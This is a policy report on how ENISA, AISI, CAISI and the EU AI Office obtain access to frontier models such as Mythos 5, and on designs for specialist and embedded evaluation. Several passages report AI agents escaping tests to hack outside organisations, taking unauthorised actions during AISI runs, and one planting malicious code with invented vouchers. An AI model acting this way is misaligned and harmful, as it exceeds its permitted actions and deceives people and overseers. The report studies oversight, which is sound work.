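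The Commission began looking for suitable people well before it had the power. Bertuzzi (March 2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that the Commission's network of evaluators was helping to define how to evaluate the riskiest models. The Commission might also use the network to shortlist qualified reviewers.

The AI Office needs staff to use its legal powers, and it began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It is also unclear how far the AI Act covers models still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this doubt about AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests and hacked outside organisations. If the Act doesn't cover such models, Article 92 may apply only after a release, when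 AISI and CAISI have often finished their tests.

Two other EU bodies test models. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, is studying leading American, European and Chinese systems. The Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the JRC runs them on its own secure computers and has not asked their developers for special access. The JRC therefore needs no intermediary for these models, and their developers cannot cut off its access.

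The other body is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is itself a specialist overseer. The AI Act doesn't give ENISA its own power to demand access to a model, so it needs developers' consent or the Commission's help to access closed ones.

| | UK: AISI | US: CAISI | EU: Article 92 | EU: ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who deals with the developer? | AISI | CAISI, though the White House and the rest of the Commerce Department also influence releases | The Commission, through the AI Office | ENISA and the Commission |
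| Does access rest on law or consent? | Consent | Consent, alongside binding export controls | Law | Consent |
| Who tests? | AISI, with help from other agencies | CAISI, with agencies in the TRAINS taskforce | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints | ENISA |
| Who receives the results? | AISI and often the developer; it publishes some | CAISI; how widely it shares them is unclear | The Commission | ENISA; whom it must tell is unclear |
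| What is not public? | The full terms, and what regulators receive | The full terms, and the details of the June framework | Any evaluation under way | The terms, and which safeguards are on |

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided not to make it generally available and instead offered it to a limited group of partners for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI was one of the first testers outside the United States, but ENISA did not get access.

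On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not given her office access to the model. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had declined to attend, citing short notice. Sioli said her office's analysis had found significant capabilities in the model, which suggests the office could learn a good deal without access, though it could not check those capabilities by using the model.

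The pressure on Anthropic increased that month. Thirty members of the Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to get access. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its latest cyber model in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who was leading its talks. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, it would make sure it got Mythos if necessary.

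At the end of May Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Glasswing, Bloomberg Law reported on 1 June in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But ENISA said nothing had been confirmed, and a source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the two sides still had to agree on how to guarantee "secure access". The exact conditions are not public, but ENISA could use the model only for defence. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the nature and scope of ENISA's access took months to settle.

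In June Anthropic released a second model, Claude Mythos 5, to approved partners and a more restricted version, Claude Fable 5, for general use. On 12 June an American export order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic switched both off worldwide, and even its employees outside the United States could not use them.

Some early testers kept their access to Mythos Preview after the order, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Constantin describes ENISA as having been cut off, but other reports say that ENISA had only an agreement in principle, so the order probably stopped it from getting access rather than taking away access it already had.

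The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations, with at least one exception. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's July tests of Mythos 5.

On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). News reports gave the wait as either five months, the time since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or three, roughly the time since it released Mythos 5 and made ENISA an offer. ENISA can't have waited five months for Mythos 5 itself, because Anthropic had not released it in April.

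By then ENISA also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September.

### The version ENISA did not get

Anthropic had already replaced Mythos 5 when ENISA's access to it became public. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA could not use the new model. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a group of American organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

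ENISA's loss depends on what it wanted to learn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model compares the two versions on several cyber tests. In one, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 221. In another, which measured whether the models could find flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in 78.7% of trials and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. An agency that wanted help finding flaws in European software would therefore have lost little by using the older version, but one that wanted to know how dangerous the newest model was would have underestimated it.

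ENISA was testing the older version, Mythos 5, which might also need closer supervision. Ticong reports an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulated runs, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict how the models behave in real use.

Some outsiders used Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days with the model, including its visible reasoning, to study whether it could automate AI research. Anthropic could therefore arrange a test before launch when it had a tester it was willing to use. It might not have been able to give ENISA access as quickly, because ENISA had a different purpose and may have needed different safeguards.

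### What could have caused the delay?

The known dates divide the 156 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the confirmation of access to Mythos 5 into five periods.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Known obstacles to ENISA's access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 1 June | 55 | Anthropic had not publicly offered it a model |
| 1 June to 12 June | 11 | The two sides had not agreed on terms |
| 12 June to 30 June | 18 | The US order barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 |
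| 30 June to 2 August | 33 | Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 largely to American organisations; terms apparently unsettled |
| 2 August to 10 September | 39 | Much the same, but the AI Office now had its powers |

Anthropic's choices best explain the first 55 days. It decided who could join Glasswing, and it had let AISI test Mythos Preview in April, so it was willing to work with some government testers abroad. It may have had good reasons to expand slowly. A model that finds flaws quickly is dangerous if it leaks, and software makers needed time to fix the flaws it had already found. OpenAI's offer in May shows that it judged the matter differently, although it also stood to gain from looking more cooperative than its rival.

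American policy fully explains only 18 days of ENISA's wait for Mythos 5. It may have contributed for much longer, since the model stayed largely within the United States after the order ended. If Anthropic needed the US government's approval for new partners, as CNBC's sources said, ENISA may have been waiting for that approval as well as for Anthropic. But AISI was using Mythos 5 in July, so the United States was not keeping it from every foreign government. ENISA's quick access to GPT-6 Astra also suggests that by September there was no general ban on giving European agencies powerful cyber models.

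Concerns about ENISA's security were reasonable, given what happened at AISI in July. According to Ticong, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. A person rejected it, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

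Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. It isn't clear whether the pause affected ENISA, but it came at about the time ENISA and Anthropic would have been settling their terms. The EU is building a secure platform through ENISA and the JRC where sectors such as energy and finance can test AI tools on mock networks. It is not due until the end of 2026, so Anthropic evidently did not insist on waiting for it.

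The Commission's involvement could also have added time. Anthropic sent its offer to the Commission, and the AI Office had been holding its own talks. Each extra body has to agree on who may use the model, who is responsible if something goes wrong and who gets the findings. But OpenAI also dealt with the Commission. If the Commission alone had caused months of delay, ENISA would probably have waited months for GPT-6 Astra as well, unless earlier negotiations with OpenAI had already settled the difficult questions.

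The AI Office's new powers may have helped end ENISA's wait for access. Regnier warned in May that the Commission would use them if necessary, and the access was confirmed 39 days after they took effect. A developer that expects a legal demand has a reason to agree terms first. The Next Web treats the access as an early example of the AI Act at work, but there is no public evidence that the Commission made a request under Article 92, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure led to the agreement.

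It is also uncertain whether an Article 92 request would have worked. The Act covers general-purpose models that developers place on the EU market, and Anthropic had not put Mythos 5 on general sale. The AI Office could have replied that Fable 5 was the same model under another name, but it might then have had to argue that it was entitled to the version with fewer safeguards. Even if it had won that argument, the Commission would have had to appoint suitable experts or find another lawful way for ENISA's staff to take part.

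I think the main cause of the delay was Anthropic's choices until June, and a mixture of American policy and security terms after that. The evidence that the Commission contributed is weaker. We can't tell how many days each cause added, because several overlapped.

### Why the case does not measure the cost of an intermediary

A fair test would compare two agencies with similar staff and security that asked the same developer for the same model at the same time, one directly and the other through a central body. ENISA's experience with OpenAI and Anthropic is far from such a test, because GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 were different products under different restrictions, and ENISA had already received earlier OpenAI models. Comparing ENISA's first request to each developer would be fairer, but the dates of its first request to OpenAI and of the reply aren't public.

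ENISA's one-week wait for GPT-6 Astra may also be less significant than it seems, depending on which version it received. A week was very quick for a version with relaxed safeguards, but there was little to negotiate if ENISA received the version that ordinary customers could use. The Commission and Anthropic haven't said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received either, so we can't be sure that the two kinds of access were alike.

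ENISA and AISI dealt with the same developer, Anthropic, but their situations differed in almost every other way. AISI had worked with Anthropic for years and had a record of testing its models. AISI is also a central institute, so its faster access suggests, if anything, that an established intermediary may get a model sooner than a specialist making its first request, not that central bodies cause delay.

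CISA also lacked Mythos Preview in the spring, even though it is an American agency and did not have to negotiate through the European Commission. Something else must have kept the model from it. We don't know what, but CISA may not have asked in time.

Better records would make these comparisons more useful. By October, ENISA had models from Google as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI. For each developer, the Commission could publish the dates when ENISA first asked for a model, the developer agreed, the two sides settled their security terms, any other government approved, and ENISA ran its first test. Most of these dates would reveal nothing about a model or its weaknesses. If the same stage took longest with all three developers, ENISA could try to shorten that stage first.

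## Which arrangements let specialists examine through a shared gate?

ENISA waited months for access to Mythos 5, but its staff could then test the model themselves. A central body can control access and still leave the testing to the specialist. Much depends on whether it approves a specialist in advance, decides each time the specialist asks, or waits for a developer to report something and then chooses which agencies to tell.

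### Reports that go on to expert agencies

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a central reporting office for the US government, called the coordinator. Developers, outside testers and whistleblowers would send it evidence that a model had a dangerous ability. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to the agencies best placed to respond. Each kind of risk would have a lead agency and a working group, and the coordinator could send a report to the whole group at once.

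In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer finds partway through training that a model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator passes the finding to CISA, the civilian cyber agency, which verifies the test and issues a warning. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find weaknesses and fix them. CISA could not do much of this with a report alone, so O'Brien and colleagues also want Congress to fund the government's AI safety institute to help other agencies run tests or audit companies' tests.

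They describe central reporting as "a floor (rather than a ceiling)", so a developer could still warn a contact at the health department directly. But the coordinator would choose which reports to forward, and several experts they consulted warned that small gains in ability can add up. If the coordinator forwarded only reports of big jumps, the biologists would not see the small gains accumulating. The coordinator could avoid this by sending each working group every report in its field and noting which ones it considers urgent.

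The design also depends on someone recognising a result as dangerous and reporting it. If a developer sees the model's help with a laboratory method as ordinary competence and does not report it, the coordinator has nothing to forward.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that biosecurity and cyber agencies might be the preferred recipients of information in their own fields, and that developers could tell only some parts of government about a dangerous ability. Independent experts would receive the methods and results of biological risk tests and a description of the safeguards. Only the government would get the list of biology papers and datasets used in training.

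An outside virologist could then learn that a model supplies a missing laboratory step, but not whether the step came from a paper in its training data. If it did, the developer might remove that paper from the next model's training data, but would need another remedy if the model had worked out the step itself. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, so a developer and an expert could easily disagree about which one a document belongs to.

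Kolt and colleagues leave open when a developer should report. O'Brien and colleagues point to American rules on cyber incidents as precedents. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and guidelines for federal agencies allow one hour.

### Approving the specialist once

Approving specialists once could spare them the repeated vetting that platform researchers face. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with different tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. A biosecurity group could earn an endorsement in biology and then arrange sessions with developers, without asking the accrediting body to approve each question. A separate "auditor of auditors" could withdraw the accreditation of a group that did poor work.

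Britain's authorised-tester scheme for child abuse imagery has a similar structure, and accreditation would share its main gap. Permission to test does not oblige a developer to provide a model, so the law would have to require developers to give accredited specialists access to their models, and a regulator would have to enforce this. The accrediting body should judge only an applicant's skill, security and conflicts of interest. Otherwise, it could block an investigation it disliked by rejecting the equality body that wanted to carry it out.

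A joint test team suits a specialist who lacks the engineers to work alone. The safety institute arranges access and runs the equipment, and the specialist joins its staff for the test, much as national and European supervisors work together on large euro-area banks. The terms should let her question the model herself, keep the raw transcripts and record any disagreement with the findings. Otherwise she may end up writing tasks for others to run, as Kenya's institute did in the 2025 joint exercise. A joint team also depends on the institute keeping its own access.

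### Secure rooms and sealed computers

A secure room lets a specialist read documents or use a model without taking anything out. The safeguards that Charnock and colleagues collected from other industries include screening and escorting visitors, limiting each person to the material their task requires, and dividing duties among several people. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. For example, an agency that sends a lawyer, an engineer and a biologist should choose the biologist to read the model's answers about viruses if only one person may see them.

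These rooms protect the company's secrets better than they protect a weapons physicist's, because her questions stay in the company's logs. A secure enclave could help, because this sealed part of a computer chip can process data without letting the computer's owner read it. The company would load the model and the physicist would load her questions, and each would see only the results they had agreed to release.

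Zero-knowledge proofs have a narrower use. This cryptographic method could let a developer prove that a score came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights.

Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently and take less work to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Citing 2024 work on enclaves by Trask and colleagues, they note that all the parties still have to be online at the same time. This is a minor nuisance for a fixed set of questions, but if a biologist keeps thinking of new ones, everyone has to stay connected until she has finished. The parties also have to decide beforehand what the enclave will release. If it releases only a score, she can't see which answers were wrong.

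Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The AI would then be the intermediary, and it might leave out the same engineer's note that a human generalist would miss. The specialist could check the AI by asking it to summarise documents she has already read.

### Outsiders inside the companies

The trials of late 2026 put people inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that employee-like access lets evaluators study risks that depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear way to escalate disputes.

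Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in six METR staff in October and provided them with equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

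| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI speeds up its research | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can say that it did, and whether this affected important evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and then OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
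| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | It will publish findings as it goes, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

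METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested the redaction rules three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly how much is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

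Anthropic did not prevent METR from disagreeing with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The OpenAI agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, the team has to involve the company before any substantial conversation.

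Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the project, but concludes it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Transluce likewise says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

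Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, provided the company cannot keep extending it.

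### Would it suit a narrow specialist?

A biosecurity evaluator could use much of this arrangement. She would want to use a helpful-only model, see the biology in the training data and talk to the engineers who filtered it, all of which is easier to arrange on site. But Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR, including SecureBio, less access and more limited rights to publish.

The rule about conversations could be a serious obstacle for her. An engineer might mention over lunch that an unreleased model had started filling gaps in laboratory methods. Under Apollo Research's terms, she could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or she found other evidence. She could test the model herself if her agreement covered it, but under Transluce's terms she could not publish the result while OpenAI used the model only internally.

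A public agency may care less about publishing its findings than about sharing them with the rest of the government. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A biosecurity agency would need the right to send its own complete findings, including those on unreleased models, to ministers and the health service.

The arrangement fits the other specialists less well. A cyber agency could learn much about a model inside OpenAI, but it could not bring in the plans of the national power grid. A child-safety specialist could read the company's test records and examine its filters, but would need legal protection before trying to generate an illegal image. An equality body examining hiring tools would gain very little, because employers hold the rejected applications, so a right to visit employers would help it more than working at the developer.

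### Government teams inside the companies

All of these evaluators are there because a company invited them. A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. O'Brien and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that the government could install one or more auditors at each leading developer to oversee the company's tests and see the results.

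A government evaluator would not lose access for annoying the company. But a general AI regulator could fill its team at the company with machine-learning engineers, so the biosecurity agency would still have to send its questions through intermediaries. The specialist agency needs the right to second its own staff to the team, or at least to join it when a biological question comes up.

Continuous supervision would go further. Under this proposal, a public authority would assign a permanent team to each leading developer, with the power to demand almost any document, question staff and attend internal meetings. The team would read frequent routine reports and sometimes examine one subject in depth. It could work outside the company's offices, as British bank supervisors generally do. A biologist would have little to do with the routine reports, but could lead an examination when scores on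 biological tests rose or an outsider raised a concern.

Such teams are large. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight biggest bank groups. Placing a team of 15 at each of five AI developers would take 75 people, about twice as many as the EU's AI Office had when it began enforcement. The proposal is more practical for AI than for most industries because few companies build the most advanced models.

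### When the central body misses its deadline

The platform-data rules give coordinators 80 working days to decide, but researchers gain nothing if the deadline passes without a decision. A stronger rule would then let the specialist go straight to the company, as the FDIC has been able to do since 2010 when another supervisor objects to an examination. The central body could still coordinate, and would lose control of the request only if it missed the deadline.

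An intermediary could defeat this deadline by refusing every request on the last day. The law should therefore require the intermediary to give reasons for a refusal, and should limit the allowed reasons and provide a quick appeal. The deadline also has to apply to access itself, so that a brief reply does not satisfy it.

The fallback needs a limit for helpful-only models with dangerous abilities, because an unprepared agency is not safe to admit just because a deadline was missed. The law could still require the agency to work in an approved secure room.

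The table compares the designs as a law might set them up, except for the embedded evaluators, whose terms are those of late 2026.

| Design | Who approves | What the specialist sees | How long it may take | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reporting | The coordinator decides what to forward | Reports, and the model if a testing body helps | Perhaps 72 hours for the report; no set time for a test | The developer or a whistleblower can still go to the agency |
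| Accreditation | The accrediting body, once | Whatever its endorsement covers | Perhaps months at first, then days | It can reapply; a regulator can order a developer to admit it |
| Joint test team | The safety institute, on terms agreed with the developer | The same model and transcripts as the institute | As long as the institute needs to get access | It needs a separate right to ask the developer |
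| Secure room or enclave | Whoever controls the room, under agreed rules | Material on site, or results from the enclave | Days once the system exists | An appeal to the regulator |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Whatever the agreement covers | Weeks to agree terms, then quick | It can publicly report the refusal |
| Deadline fallback | The central body, until time runs out | What the law lets it demand from the company | The deadline plus the company's response time | An appeal, or direct access if nobody answers |

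### One urgent question, three designs

Suppose a virologist tells a biosecurity agency on a Monday that a model released the previous week supplied a step that was missing from a published laboratory method. The agency wants to know whether a beginner could get the same help. The times below are assumptions for three well-run systems.

Under central reporting, the agency first asks the coordinator whether anyone has reported this ability. If the developer noticed it before release, the coordinator may already have a report, which the agency's biologists can read that morning. If there is no report, the coordinator asks the developer for its existing test results on Tuesday, receives them on Friday and forwards them the next Monday. The developer tested only how the model answered experts' questions, so to find out about beginners, the agency has to arrange a new test through the safety institute,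 which has its own queue.

Under accreditation, two of the agency's biologists already hold the biology endorsement, and the developer has a secure room and standard terms. The agency gives notice on Monday, and the biologists start on Wednesday. They try the public version first, describing the problem as a beginner would, and then the helpful-only version to see what the safeguards block. By evening they have asked dozens of questions, each prompted by an earlier answer. If the developer had turned them away, the agency would have had to ask the regulator for an order, which could easily have taken longer than the test.

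With a deadline fallback, the agency asks the central regulator for a test, and the law gives the regulator five working days to start one or refuse with reasons. If the regulator acts promptly, its engineers can help the biologists. If it has done nothing by the end of the following Monday, the agency can go to the company on Tuesday. The agency could then begin that week if it already has screened staff and an agreed secure room, but otherwise it could wait for weeks.

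Accreditation is fastest here because the agency and the developer did the slow work before the virologist called. But the agency has to keep trained and screened biologists available at all times, even in years when nobody calls. A deadline fallback costs less to keep ready but works much better for an agency that already has accreditation.

### Cost, leaks, capture and too few experts

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their coordinator would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 a report, which covers sorting and forwarding but not the specialists' tests. Testing is expensive. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though for a wide range of work. Agencies can share secure rooms and engineers, and developers can cover some of the cost. For example, OpenAI will pay for computing in Transluce's pilot, while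 Transluce takes no fee. If developers had to fund specialists' work generally, a levy set by law would be safer than having them pay examiners they had chosen.

Developers worry that more visitors will mean more leaks. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. Both attacks were on METR's own systems, so they are a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, but a weaker reason to keep specialists out.

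Capture is harder to prevent. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to share their outlook, or avoid criticism that could get them removed. Before METR's staff moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few people, was too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its public disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence of independence, but one disagreement can't show what METR would do if its access were at stake.

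A legal right of entry would deal with the threat of losing access but not with friendships between evaluators and company staff, so Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry, in either direction. Staff at specialist agencies can return to work on laboratories or power stations, so they don't depend on AI companies for a career, but this gives further protection only if the agency rotates them.

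The shortage of experts limits every design. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. An agency can pair a biologist with an institute's engineer, so that neither has to know both fields. If one such pair spent two weeks at each of five developers every quarter, the visits would take 40 weeks a year, leaving 12 for holidays, reports and urgent cases. This schedule might be just enough for regular checks, but one pair could not examine every model from a company that releases four in seven weeks.
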